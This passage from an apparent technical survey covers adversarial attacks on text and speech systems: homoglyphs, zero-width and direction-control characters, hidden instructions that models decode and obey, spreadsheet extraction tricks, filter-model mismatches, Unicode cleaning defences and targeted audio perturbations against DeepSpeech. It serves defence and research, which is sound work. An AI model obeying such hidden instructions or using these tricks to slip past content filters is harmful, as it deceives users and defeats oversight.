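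A model can instead learn from altered text. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained their news classifier on HotFlip examples, which cut the attack's success rate from 98.16% to 69.32%. Training on random letter changes cut it only to 95.63%. Unlike adversarial training on images, HotFlip training slightly improved accuracy on clean text, from 91.7% to 92.4%. The attack still often succeeded, partly because training used a weaker version than testing did. To save time, the training version made all its edits at once after a single gradient computation.

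Results conflict on whether retraining a model on adversarial examples helps it resist synonym attacks. Jin and colleagues retrained BERT on examples generated by TextFooler, and its accuracy under attack on film-review sentences rose from 11.5% to 18.7%. Morris and colleagues tried the same kind of training and found no significant gain when they averaged the results of five runs.

Hauser and colleagues use random replacements, which take much less computation to make than adversarial examples. During training, they replace important words with random neighbours in vector space. When the model is in use, they make eight copies of each text, randomly replace 40% of the words in each apart from function words, and add up the model's scores. On AG News, the training alone reduced TextFooler's success rate from 84.99% to 52.37%, and adding the eight copies reduced it to 3.93%. Accuracy on unaltered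 text fell by less than one point.

The last figure probably overstates the protection. Hauser and colleagues describe the copies as reversing attacks that had already succeeded, which suggests the attacker had not accounted for the random replacements. Image defences based on randomness looked similarly strong until attackers averaged over many random draws.

Certification covers every permitted combination of word substitutions at once. If 20 words in a review can each take five forms, there are about 95 trillion versions, far too many to test one by one. Interval bound propagation instead computes a range for each word that contains the vectors of all its permitted forms, then carries these ranges through the network layer by layer. If the final score for "negative" must lie between 2.1 and 3.4 and the score for "positive" between 0.5 and 1.8, no combination of substitutions can change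 the answer. But the ranges tend to widen at each layer, and Hauser and colleagues noted in 2021 that the method did not scale to large models.

Other methods adapt randomised smoothing to text by hiding or replacing random words instead of adding noise to pixels. *S-GBT* (2026) addresses certification against word substitution.

A certificate of this kind covers only the substitutions on a permitted list, so an attacker can still use a synonym that is missing from it. But if the list is too broad and lets "sappy" replace "romantic", the model has to give the same answer for both words and loses a distinction that matters for judging a review. A guarantee for synonyms also does not protect against misspellings or an added trigger phrase.

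## Homoglyphs, invisible characters and reordered text

An attacker can also change a text without changing how it looks. Software stores text as code points, and a font supplies the shape, or glyph, displayed for each one. People read the glyphs, but a language model processes tokens computed from the code points, so two strings that look identical can give it different inputs.

*Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) points out that language systems of the time had no built-in information about which characters look alike. They treated characters as separate symbols, or started training with a random vector for each. A model can learn that two characters are interchangeable only if its training data include texts that use one in place of the other.

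*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports that homoglyphs and invisible characters survived transmission over SMS and its successor, RCS, and looked the same on Android and iOS phones.

### One word from screen to tokens

The word "panda" can be written entirely in Latin letters or with the Cyrillic letter а (U+0430) as its second letter. Computers usually store text in UTF-8, which uses one byte for a basic Latin letter and two for a Cyrillic one. The byte values below are exact, but the tokens are illustrative because each tokeniser has its own vocabulary.

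| Stage | Latin letters only | With Cyrillic а |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | panda | pаnda |
| Code points | U+0070, U+0061, U+006E, U+0064, U+0061 | U+0070, U+0430, U+006E, U+0064, U+0061 |
| Bytes (hexadecimal) | 70 61 6E 64 61 | 70 D0 B0 6E 64 61 |
| Older whole-word tokeniser | "panda" | "unknown" |
| Byte-level tokeniser | "panda" | "p", "а", "nda" |

The older tokeniser treats the altered word like a misspelling that is missing from its dictionary, so all information about the panda is lost.

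A byte-level tokeniser starts from single bytes and joins neighbours that often occurred together in its training text. It can join the Latin version into one whole word. In the altered version, it joins the bytes D0 and B0 into the letter а, which is common in Russian text, but doesn't join that letter to its neighbours, because a Cyrillic а rarely appears next to a Latin p or n. No information is lost, but the model has to recognise the word from three pieces that normally appear in other contexts.

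Many tokenisers fall between these two designs. They split an unfamiliar word into known pieces but still output an "unknown" token for a character outside their vocabulary.

In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) give an example from Google Translate, which correctly translated "paypal" into Russian as "PayPal". When they replaced a Latin "a" with the Cyrillic "а", it returned "папа", the Russian word for "father".

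Splitting words into more pieces also makes a text longer for the model. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) describes a test that used only the first 512 tokens of each text. This cut off the end of 5.2% of clean texts, 87.3% of texts full of homoglyphs and 99.4% of texts full of zero-width spaces.

### Four kinds of hidden edit

Boucher and colleagues divide these attacks into invisible characters, homoglyphs, direction controls and deletion controls.

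Invisible characters include the zero-width space and the zero-width joiner, which have legitimate uses in formatting. An invisible character between two words can add an "unknown" token. Inside a word, it can also make the tokeniser split the word into shorter ones. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) describes a test of 235 Unicode control and format characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file. Of these, 130 left no visible trace, though some might show up in other programs. Most software draws a box or a question mark in place of a rare character that the font lacks, so such a character is not invisible.

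Homoglyphs replace visible characters, as in the panda example. If the model's vocabulary includes the altered word or character, the model uses a vector learned from few examples, which probably works less well. How similar two characters look depends on the font. The Unicode Consortium publishes one list of characters that should look the same and another of characters that people might confuse. Scammers have long used such resemblances to deceive people. In July 2000, for example, a scam collected PayPal passwords through a web address that spelled "PayPal" with a capital I instead of the final small L.

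Direction controls let an author override the usual text direction where left-to-right scripts mix with right-to-left ones such as Arabic and Hebrew. An attacker can use them to store characters in one order and display them in another. The model receives the stored order. In one of Boucher and colleagues' examples, a reader sees an instruction to send money to account 1234, but the stored digits are 4321, and the French translation names account 4321. Numbers are especially vulnerable because they still look valid when their digits are reordered.

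Deletion controls, such as the backspace character, date from teletype machines. A backspace removes the preceding character from the display, but the model receives both characters. *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (Boucher, 2024) notes that attacks using these controls are harder to carry out, because most systems omit deleted text when a user copies a passage. The attacker usually has to send the stored text directly to the model.

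### Tests on eight systems

Boucher and colleagues tested all four kinds of edit on five open models and three commercial services. The open models translated English into French, detected toxic comments, judged whether one sentence follows from another, found names in text and classified emotions. The commercial services were Google's and Microsoft's translators and Google's toxicity detector, Perspective.

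The black-box attack used differential evolution, which starts from random sets of edits, combines them into new sets, and keeps a new set if it does at least as much damage as the one it would replace. The budget was 0 to 5 edits, each of which was an invisible character, a homoglyph, a reordering, or an extra letter followed by a backspace. The search ran for at most ten rounds, so a longer one might have found more damaging edits.

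Homoglyphs and direction and deletion control characters reduced the performance of IBM's open toxicity classifier by up to 75% on 250 toxic comments. In one example, deletion characters lowered the toxicity score of a short insult from 96.8% to 8.2%.

The team also ran targeted attacks on the sentence-pair task, in which the model labels each pair "follows", "contradicts" or "neither". They targeted each label in turn for 100 pairs. With five edits, the attacks succeeded up to 80.0% of the time, but about 33% would have succeeded with no edits because one of the three target labels was always correct. When the attacker saw only the model's chosen label, not its scores, the best rate was 79.6%. Withholding scores therefore gave almost no protection, although it greatly increases the number of queries needed to attack an image classifier.

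Targeted attacks on the emotion classifier, which has six labels, succeeded up to 79.2% of the time. Those on the name finder succeeded up to 90.2% of the time, but the criterion for success was easier to meet. An attack succeeded if the model gave the target label to at least one token, so a sentence that already contains a person's name can count as a success for the label "person" without any edit.

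The commercial translators were vulnerable too, although the team tested them on only 20 sentences because of the cost. Edits made for Google's translator also worsened Microsoft's translations, and vice versa.

With ten edits, the hidden attacks misled the sentence-pair model about as often as five attacks that make visible changes, including TextBugger and DeepWordBug. A larger perturbation budget eventually makes changes to an image visible, but a text can contain any number of hidden edits and look the same.

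### Why invisible characters sometimes had no effect

Invisible characters had no effect on three of the five open models: the toxicity classifier, the name finder and the emotion classifier. Boucher and colleagues suggest that these models' training data may have included such characters. For the toxicity classifier, they think it more likely that the tokeniser ignored them.

An experiment by Pajola and Conti (2021), in *Fall of Giants*, supports the second explanation. They trained four similar networks to classify tweets as positive or negative. Two read the text letter by letter and two word by word. In each pair, one network discarded unrecognised items and the other replaced them with an "unknown" token. Pajola and Conti then put invisible characters into the negative words of about 75,000 negative tweets. The table shows the share of these tweets that each network misclassified as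 positive.

| Network reads | Unrecognised items | Original tweets | One invisible character per negative word | One between all its letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Discarded | 5.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Letters | "Unknown" token | 7.6% | 12.5% | 21.3% |
| Words | Discarded | 6.9% | 37.8% | 37.2% |
| Words | "Unknown" token | 6.3% | 37.3% | 36.6% |

The network that read text letter by letter and discarded unrecognised characters lost only the invisible ones, so it still received every negative word intact. For the networks that read text word by word, a single invisible character made the whole word unrecognisable, and adding more to the same word did no further harm.

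### Zero-width characters in commercial services

Pajola and Conti tested the same two kinds of edit on 12 text services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, using 1,094 hateful tweets. The edits affected every service except Amazon's sentiment analyser, and eight were strongly affected. The table gives the median negativity score from each company's sentiment analyser, on a scale where 1 is the most negative.

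| Sentiment service | Original tweets | One invisible character per negative word | One between all its letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Google | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| IBM | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Microsoft | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

The edits had less effect on the two services built to detect abuse. Under the heavier edit, the median toxicity score fell from 0.95 to 0.83 for Perspective and from 0.99 to 0.86 for Microsoft's content moderator. Pajola and Conti suspect that both services process text character by character, because they have to handle the misspellings common on social media.

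All four translators gave different results for at least one kind of edit. Google Translate turned the threat "I wanna kill you" into the Italian for "I love you". The attackers had not aimed for this result and could not control what a translator produced. They chose where to put the characters with a simple rule instead of a search. The figures therefore show how the services of 2021 handled unexpected characters, but a more careful attacker might have done more damage.

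### Slowing a model down

Hidden edits can also make a model take longer to respond. Researchers call an input designed to do this a sponge example. An attacker who sends many of them could overload a service, and a person checking the requests would see ordinary sentences.

Boucher and colleagues repeated their search on the open English-to-French translator, this time keeping the edits that increased its running time. The attacks at least doubled the time per sentence. Direction controls caused the largest slowdown, probably in part because each reordering inserts ten characters, while an invisible character adds one. An earlier attack by some of the same researchers had slowed translation more by putting Chinese characters into Russian text, but any reader would notice those.

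### How current language models handle homoglyphs

Large language models were trained on far more text than the systems of 2021, including text with stray characters, and most use tokenisers that can represent any character. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (Wen, Zhu and Chen, 2024) was an early test of such models. It applied the four kinds of hidden edit to computer code and asked three GPT models whether the code matched a description. Performance fell as the share of altered characters rose from 20% to 100%. But the correct answer was always "yes", so a model that answered "no" because it had noticed the corrupted code was also marked wrong.

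*Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) measured how often five small open models, with 3 to 9 billion weights each, misunderstood a request. Each model received the same 300 requests in several written forms.

| Form of the request | Misunderstood |
|---|---|
| Plain text | 0.27% |
| With invisible characters | 0.67% |
| With homoglyphs | 6.33% |

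Invisible characters hardly affected comprehension, and homoglyphs caused a misunderstanding about once in 16 requests. The comparison is inexact because the homoglyph version also contained an emoji and the invisible-character version was reworded as a question. The true rates of misunderstanding may be higher, because the requests were harmful and a short refusal counted as understanding, even though a model can refuse without understanding every word.

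Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, produced Cyrillic text in response to 23 of the 300 homoglyph versions. The Cyrillic letters in them apparently made the model more likely to write in Russian or a related language, much as one such letter led Google Translate to output "папа".

Larger models can often work out what altered text should say. Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, wanted to write homework questions that students could read but AI systems would answer wrongly. Swapping characters alone failed. ChatGPT and Gemini solved a well-known textbook problem even after the team had altered nearly every character and people found it hard to read. The models also restored a word the team had deleted, which suggests they recognised the problem from their training data.

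The team then used this familiarity to mislead the models. In one textbook puzzle, the solver must measure four gallons of water with jugs of 8, 5 and 3 gallons. The researchers replaced the 8 with an unusual character that looks like a 6. A person would solve the puzzle for a 6-gallon jug, but Gemini could not identify the character and assumed the usual 8. In another question, ChatGPT commented that some symbols had not displayed properly and then solved the standard textbook version.

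Alexander and colleagues report fooling both systems on all 69 questions in the main test, in an average of 1.5 attempts for ChatGPT and 1.7 for Gemini. This is not a general failure rate, because they selected characters that the models had already failed to recognise and reworded questions where necessary. They also did not name the model versions or give an error rate for the unaltered questions. In at least one case they altered no characters, so homoglyphs did not cause the model's error.

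### Instructions that people cannot see

Besides disrupting words, invisible characters can encode a whole message, which a model might decode and obey while the reader sees only ordinary text. Graves (2026) tested this in *Reverse CAPTCHA* with 30 trivia questions. Each contained a hidden instruction to give a particular wrong answer, and Graves counted how often the model gave only that answer.

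The test covered five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, all since superseded, and produced 8,308 responses. Graves varied whether the model could run code and whether the prompt explained that the text contained a hidden message. The table shows the share of hidden instructions that each model followed, averaged over prompts with and without that explanation.

| Model | Could not run code | Could run code |
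|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

Running code made a large difference because the model could decode the message with a short program instead of token by token. The result also depended on how Graves encoded the message. With hints and code, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the instructions in one encoding and almost none in the other, while Claude Opus 4 followed all of the instructions in the second.

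Most of the high rates depended on the hints. Without hints, no model followed more than 1.1% of the instructions when it could not run code, and models that could run code followed between 0% and 11%. An attacker who plants a message in a web page or an email normally controls only that text and cannot add hints elsewhere in the prompt, so the lower rates better represent this threat. Even a rate of a few percent could be useful to an attacker who can place the same message where many AI agents will read it.

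### Files that look different to people and models

A similar gap can arise before the text reaches the tokeniser. When someone uploads an Office document to an AI assistant, a program called an extractor usually converts it to text first, and may not follow the rules that Word, Excel or PowerPoint use to display it. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a budget spreadsheet that stores a total of 1,000,000 but uses a number format that displays amounts in thousands. A person sees $1,000, while common extractors pass on 1,000,000.

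Li examined ten widely used extractors and found 19 places in Office files where at least one read text that people cannot see, and 12 others where at least one left out text that people can see. Extractors also must choose an order for the text boxes on a slide, because the file format does not define one. An attacker can change the order in which the model receives the boxes by moving them slightly, while the slide looks the same. The effect resembles that of direction controls but needs no special characters.

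Li built five attacks from these differences and tried them on four chat assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and four coding agents. Each system failed on at least one attack, and Gemini failed on all five. The number-format attack worked on all four assistants and three of the four agents in at least nine out of ten trials. None of the files contained instructions to the model. A more capable model might still make the error, because the extracted text may not show that the spreadsheet displays a different amount.

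Someone who compares the assistant's answer with the open document can notice the discrepancy. The risk is greatest when one person checks the file and another acts on the model's summary of it.

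## Cleaning Unicode text before a model reads it

A developer can undo most hidden edits before the text reaches the tokeniser. The mildest method, Unicode normalisation, merges different encodings of the same character. Stronger methods delete invisible characters, replace look-alike characters, or render the text as an image and read it back with optical character recognition. These methods stop more attacks but can damage ordinary text.

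### Normalisation

Unicode often has more than one way to store a character. The letter "é" can be a single code point or a plain "e" followed by a combining accent, a code point that adds a mark to the character before it. A program that compares code points would treat the two spellings of "café" as different words.

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines four ways to remove these differences, including NFC and NFKC. NFC splits each character into its basic parts, puts any accents in a fixed order, and rejoins the parts wherever a single code point exists for them. NFKC also replaces stylistic variants with ordinary characters.

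| Input | After NFC | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|
| "e" and a combining acute accent | é | é |
| Full-width Ａ, used in East Asian text | Ａ | A |
| Superscript in 2⁵ | 2⁵ | 25 |
| Cyrillic а (U+0430) | а | а |
| Zero-width space | unchanged | unchanged |

NFKC does not convert the Cyrillic "а" to the Latin "a" because they are different letters, even though they look alike. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), a homoglyph attack on a detector of machine-written text succeeded 41% of the time, both with and without NFKC.

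NFKC can also change the meaning of a text, as when it turns 2⁵ into 25 in a maths question. The Consortium warns that it "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". NFC is much safer, but it only protects against attacks that use equivalent encodings of the same character.

### Removing invisible characters

Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested cleaning with nine detectors of AI-written text. They set each detector to flag about 1% of unaltered human documents, then inserted zero-width characters into both human and machine documents. One detector then flagged 98% of the human documents as machine-written. After cleaning, its rate returned to 1%, and 97% of the altered documents matched the originals exactly. The other 3% differed only because the cleaning included NFKC normalization, which changed characters already present in the originals.

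All the documents were in English, which rarely needs invisible characters, but some other languages do need them. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), also known as Unicode Technical Standard 39, gives the example of a six-letter Persian word. With a zero-width non-joiner after the fourth letter, which stops it from connecting to the fifth, the word means "a letter" (as in mail). Without the non-joiner, it means "names of".

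The Sinhala spelling of "Sri Lanka" contains a zero-width joiner that fuses the first consonants into one shape, and removing it makes the first word look wrong. Many emoji also depend on joiners. The emoji of a woman at a computer consists of a woman, a joiner and a laptop, and without the joiner it displays as two pictures.

A filter can keep joiners only where they have a purpose. The Unicode Consortium's rules for usernames and other identifiers allow a non-joiner between two letters that would otherwise connect, as in some Persian words. They don't allow one inside "panda", because printed Latin letters don't connect. The rules are imperfect, since a joiner makes no visible difference in most of the positions they allow in Tamil.

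Graves likewise recommends filtering the specific patterns that encode hidden messages instead of whole categories of characters.

Boucher and colleagues recommend applying direction controls before deleting them, so that the stored order of the characters matches the order on the screen. If a program only deleted the controls in the earlier payment example, the model would still read account 4321 where a person sees 1234. A program should also apply each backspace by deleting the character before it, because removing only the backspace would leave an extra letter in the word.

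### Comparing look-alikes

Technical Standard 39 includes a procedure for testing whether two strings look alike. It converts each string into a "skeleton" and compares the skeletons. The conversion uses a table that assigns each character a prototype, which is a character or short sequence that represents all similar-looking characters. For example, the prototype of Cyrillic а is Latin a.

Suppose that someone registers the name "pаypаl" with two Cyrillic letters and a zero-width space after the first "p".

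| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Original string | p, zero-width space, Cyrillic а, y, p, Cyrillic а, l |
| 1. Split accented characters into letters and accents | no change |
| 2. Remove characters that are normally invisible | p, Cyrillic а, y, p, Cyrillic а, l |
| 3. Replace each character with its prototype | p, a, y, p, a, l, all Latin |
| 4. Split accented characters again | no change |

The skeleton of the genuine "paypal" is also "paypal", so the two names match and the website can reject the new one. The last step is needed because a prototype may contain an accented character. If the text includes right-to-left scripts or direction controls, the procedure first puts the characters in display order.

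The Consortium intends skeletons only for comparison. The table puts capital I, the digit 1 and small l in one group, with l as the prototype, so "Invoice 11" becomes "lnvoice ll". This is harmless in a comparison because both strings go through the same conversion, but it would corrupt text that a person or model has to read. The table can also change between versions of Unicode, so anyone who stores skeletons has to recompute them after each update.

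#### Checking for mixed scripts

A simpler test is to flag any word that mixes scripts. It catches "pаypаl", which combines Latin and Cyrillic letters, but misses "ѕсоре", whose letters are all Cyrillic. The skeleton method catches "ѕсоре" if the program has the Latin "scope" to compare it with.

Flagging every Cyrillic word that resembles a Latin one would produce many false alarms, so the Unicode Consortium suggests looking at the context. A Cyrillic look-alike of "circle" is reasonable in a web address that ends in the Russian .рф, but suspicious in one that ends in .com. Mixed scripts can also be legitimate. Japanese normally combines three scripts, which the standard treats as one writing system, and the Cyrillic letter in the name "Toys-Я-Us" is intentional.

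### Replacing look-alikes

A website can compare a new username with a list of protected names, but a model that reads emails has no such list. Developers therefore often replace look-alikes in the text itself, although the Consortium advises against using its table this way. Shill and Nandi used two document collections, RAID and DetectRL, to compare a hand-picked table of 47 replacements with the 1,861 entries in the Consortium's full table that map to basic Latin characters, digits or punctuation.

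| Result | 47 replacements | Full list |
|---|---|---|
| Altered characters restored, RAID | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Altered characters restored, DetectRL | 61.8% | 98.0% |
| Unaltered documents changed, RAID | 2.8% | 15.3% |
| Unaltered documents changed, DetectRL | 0.8% | 2.0% |

The small table did well on RAID because Shill and Nandi had built it for the characters used in RAID's attack. On DetectRL, which uses other characters, it missed more than a third of them. An attacker who knows the table can choose characters that aren't in it.

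The full list covers more characters than the small table but makes more errors. For example, it turns a Greek or Cyrillic look-alike of capital I into a lowercase l. On RAID, cleaning with the full list made four of the nine detectors flag more unaltered human documents, while cleaning with the small table did not increase these flags for any detector.

Tests on English text also don't show the main drawback, which is damage to Cyrillic text. The 47 replacements include the Cyrillic letters М, о, с and а, so they would turn "Москва", the Russian name for Moscow, into a mixture of four Latin letters and two Cyrillic ones, which is the kind of damage a homoglyph attack does. A developer can avoid this by replacing letters only in words that already mix scripts, but then "scope" spelled entirely in Cyrillic lookalikes is left unchanged.

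#### Where the table and NFKC disagree

The developer paultendo, in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, found 31 characters that the look-alike table and NFKC convert differently. One is the long s, "ſ", an old form of "s" that looks like an "f". NFKC turns it into "s" based on its meaning, while the table turns it into "f" based on its appearance. The other 30 are decorative versions of capital I, 0 and 1.

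The order of the two steps therefore matters. If NFKC runs first, "teſt" becomes "test" and the table has nothing left to replace. If the table runs first, the word becomes "teft", which NFKC cannot repair. In *A threat model for Unicode identifier spoofing*, paultendo surveyed twelve systems that check for look-alikes. None passed the output of NFKC to its look-alike check, and four did not normalise text at all.

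### Rendering the text and reading it back

A program can avoid tables by drawing the text as an image and converting the image back to text with optical character recognition (OCR). Invisible characters don't show up in the image, and the visible characters appear in the order a person would see them. The model needs no retraining because it still receives ordinary text.

Boucher and colleagues tested OCR as a defense in 2021 on an open English-to-French translator, using 500 adversarial examples for each kind of hidden edit. OCR stopped every attack that used invisible characters, direction controls or deletion controls, and most of those that used homoglyphs. It misread homoglyphs more often than ordinary letters, so it became less effective as the number of homoglyphs grew.

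OCR also made mistakes on unaltered sentences, which lowered the translator's BLEU score (how closely its translations match human ones) by 6.2%. The test is weak evidence of how well OCR would work against an attacker who expects it, because the team made the adversarial examples to fool the translator without OCR.

*When Vision Fails* (Boucher, Blessing and colleagues, 2023) later introduced an attack designed for the defended systems. The attack adds up to five combining accents to a text, after a search for the marks and positions that do the most damage. The accents are visible but barely hinder a human reader. The table includes two systems that use OCR and two that don't need it because they read pixels or code points directly. The best possible score on all four measures is 100.

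| System | Measure | No added accents | Five-accent budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity classifier with OCR | accuracy | 87.6 | 31.8 |
| English-to-French translator with OCR | chrF, similarity to a human translation | 60.9 | 24.2 |
| German-to-English translator that reads pixels | chrF | 57.9 | 24.5 |
| Question-answering model that reads code points | F1, overlap with the correct answer | 67.6 | 5.0 |

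Two accents were enough to push the toxicity classifier's accuracy below 50%, the level of random guessing. The team showed 194 people twelve altered comments, half of which the classifier had misjudged. On those six, between 93.8% and 99.0% of participants answered correctly.

Deleting combining accents before drawing the text stops this attack, but the program must first split accented characters into letters and accents. Otherwise, it would miss any accent that NFC has already joined to its letter, as in "é". Deletion also removes genuine accents, turning the Spanish "papá" (dad) into "papa" (potato). Where accents matter, Boucher and colleagues suggest adversarial training instead.

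Recognition models accept images of a fixed size, so a program that draws text for them has to divide a long text into several images. If a division falls in the middle of a word, the model may misread that word.

### Models that read pixels or bytes

A model that takes an image of text as input needs no separate OCR step. In *MIXAR*, Hu, Tai and colleagues (2026) trained such models in eight languages. They attacked the models by randomly replacing English letters with look-alikes, and compared them with GPT-2 and a multilingual GPT-2 trained on the same text collection as MIXAR.

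With 10% of letters replaced, the pixel models kept 54% to 83% of their original accuracy, compared with 26% to 56% for the token-based models. With 20% replaced, the largest pixel model's accuracy on simple questions about short stories fell from 34.6% to 11.4%. The token-based models scored 8.0% and 4.2% under the same attack, though they had only about a quarter as many weights.

Pixel models can also perform worse on clean text. The largest one correctly predicted the last word of an English passage 13.4% of the time, compared with 17.1% for GPT-2 and 18.8% for the multilingual version. Their robustness depends on the font. Hu and colleagues used only look-alikes that closely matched the original letters in their own fonts, and accuracy fell sharply with fonts that the models had not seen in training.

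*Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach* (2025) describes a model that reads each word as a separate image. To save time, it draws every token in a tokeniser's vocabulary in advance and looks up the images when needed.

Text still needs cleaning when a model reads bytes or code points. A model that reads bytes never has to replace a character with an "unknown" token, but the bytes don't encode what the character looks like. The model has to learn from its training text that Latin a and Cyrillic а look alike. Code points have the same limitation, and the question-answering model that read them lost the largest share of its score in the accent test.

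### Giving the filter and the model the same text

Cleaning protects a filter only if the model behind it receives the same cleaned text. If the filter reads the original and the model reads the cleaned version, homoglyphs can hide a harmful request from the filter, and cleaning then restores it for the model. If only the filter's copy is cleaned, a hidden message is removed before the filter can check it but still reaches the model.

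Such a mismatch can arise by accident. *Inference-Engine Fingerprinting Attacks are Practical* (2026) reports that three widely used programs for running language models, including vLLM, apply NFC when a model's settings request it. Two others, llama.cpp and ollama, ignore the setting. A filter and a model that run on different programs could therefore receive different code points for the same "é". Cleaning the text once, before either receives it, avoids this.

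For mainly English text, the steps fit together best in this order:

1. Apply direction controls and backspaces, so that the stored text matches the screen.
2. Remove invisible characters, except joiners that a script or emoji needs.
3. Apply NFKC, or NFC if superscripts and special symbols matter.
4. Replace look-alikes in words that mix scripts.
5. Send the result to both the filter and the model.

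The program must remove invisible characters before normalising the text, because one between an "e" and its accent would stop NFC from joining them. It should also assemble the whole prompt before cleaning it, because joining two normalised pieces can produce text that is not normalised. This happens, for example, if the first piece ends in "e" and the second begins with an accent.

Cleaning text that has already been cleaned should not change it. According to paultendo, attackers took over Spotify accounts in 2013 because the company's cleaning did not meet this requirement. A username in superscript capitals became "BIGBIRD" after one pass and "bigbird" after two, so a password reset requested for the attacker's account applied to the victim's.

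*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the original text with the cleaned version and recording what the cleaning removed. A message full of characters that control text direction may deserve a closer look even if the cleaned text seems harmless.

*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which describes a detector of AI-written text, found that cleaning the training texts removed the altered examples the detector could learn from. The final detector is therefore trained on the original texts and cleans only the texts it has to classify.

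## Attacks on speech recognition

The gradient attacks used on images also work on speech with few changes. But a recogniser outputs a whole sentence instead of one label, and the sound may have to cross a room to reach the microphone, which can destroy the perturbation. Other attacks exploit the microphone rather than the recogniser.

### From waveform to text

DeepSpeech, an early neural speech recogniser with an open version from Mozilla, takes in 16,000 air-pressure measurements, or samples, for each second of sound. It divides them into 50 frames per second and calculates how strong different frequencies are in each frame. The result is a form of spectrogram, a chart of how a sound's frequencies change over time. A neural network processes the frames in order and gives each one a probability for every letter, for a space, and for a "blank" that means no new letter.

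To get the text, DeepSpeech merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks. If "_" stands for a blank, the sequence "s s e _ e e" becomes "see", while "s s e e e" becomes "se".

Whisper, an open recogniser from OpenAI, also starts from a spectrogram but writes the transcript one token at a time, based on the sound and the tokens already written. It stops when it outputs a special end-of-text token.

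An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, whereas DeepSpeech chooses one of 28 symbols for each frame. One second of audio has 50 frames, so there are 28⁵⁰, or about 10⁷², possible sequences. A targeted attack also has to get every character right. With an independent 95% chance of success on each character, it would produce a 30-character sentence only 21% of the time. Untargeted attacks are much easier because they only have to cause some error, but an error such as a misspelled word is rarely useful to an attacker.

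### Loudness in decibels

Researchers usually give the size of an audio perturbation in decibels (dB) relative to the speech:

20·log₁₀(amplitude of the perturbation / amplitude of the speech).

At −20 dB, the perturbation's amplitude is a tenth of the speech's, and each further 20 dB decrease divides it by ten. At −35 dB, it is about 1.8% of the speech's amplitude. Some papers report a signal-to-noise ratio, which has the opposite sign, so a ratio of 35 dB means −35 dB. Papers also differ in whether they compare the loudest samples or the average strength, so their figures are only roughly comparable.

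### Making DeepSpeech output a chosen sentence

In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked DeepSpeech using its weights. To measure how far the output was from a whole target sentence, they used the loss that DeepSpeech is trained with, connectionist temporal classification (CTC). The CTC loss is the negative logarithm of the total probability of all symbol sequences that reduce to the target.

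For example, suppose a recording has two frames, the target is "a", and the network gives each frame a probability of 0.6 for "a" and 0.3 for a blank ("_"). The sequences "a a", "a _" and "_ a" all reduce to "a". Their probabilities are 0.36, 0.18 and 0.18, which add up to 0.72, so the loss is 0.33. Because the loss includes all three sequences, the attacker doesn't have to decide in advance which frame should produce which letter.

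The attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c·CTC(x + δ, t),

where t is the target sentence, while keeping the loudest sample of δ below a limit. As in the L∞ version of the Carlini-Wagner attack on images, the limit falls after each success until the attack can no longer find a solution.

Carlini and Wagner chose ten wrong sentences as targets for each of 100 recordings, and the attack produced the exact target every time. The distortion averaged −31 dB relative to the speech, or 2.8% of its amplitude, which they compare to the difference between a quiet room's background noise and a person talking. In 95% of cases, it was between −15 and −45 dB. Each extra character in the target increased the distortion by about 0.1 dB.

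The CTC loss keeps rewarding changes to letters that are already correct. If DeepSpeech outputs "ABCX" and the target is "ABCD", some of the added distortion only makes the "A" more certain. A second version of the attack used a margin loss, as Carlini and Wagner's image attack does, and reduced the average distortion to −38 dB. However, it worked reliably only when DeepSpeech chose the most likely symbol for each frame. When DeepSpeech compared many candidate transcripts, the output often resembled the target without matching it exactly.

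The attack could also make DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as speech, with an average distortion of −20 dB, or transcribe nothing when someone was speaking, with a distortion below −45 dB. Silencing speech is easier than creating it. This helps explain why long recordings are easier to attack, since the attacker can suppress the sounds that don't fit the target.

FGSM could cause transcription errors but could not produce a chosen sentence. As the perturbation grew in the FGSM direction, the loss for the target sentence fell at first, then levelled off well above the value needed to produce it. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the spectrogram calculation and the network's many steps, which make the output far from linear. The linear explanation of adversarial examples therefore fits targeted attacks on speech less well than attacks on images.

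These perturbations were so finely tuned that slight random noise removed the target sentence, and none of the examples worked when a loudspeaker played them to a microphone. Carlini and Wagner made a version that survived added noise at −30 dB by averaging over random noise during the optimisation, but its perturbation was about 10 dB louder than the original. The perturbation in a version that survived MP3 compression was about 15 dB louder, or more than five times the amplitude.

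### Hiding the perturbation under louder sounds

A perturbation at −31 dB is quiet, but people can often hear it, especially during pauses in the speech. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) uses auditory masking to hide it. A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, so the attacker can add more noise near the strong frequencies of the speech but must add less elsewhere. Audio compression uses the same effect to discard sounds that listeners would not hear.

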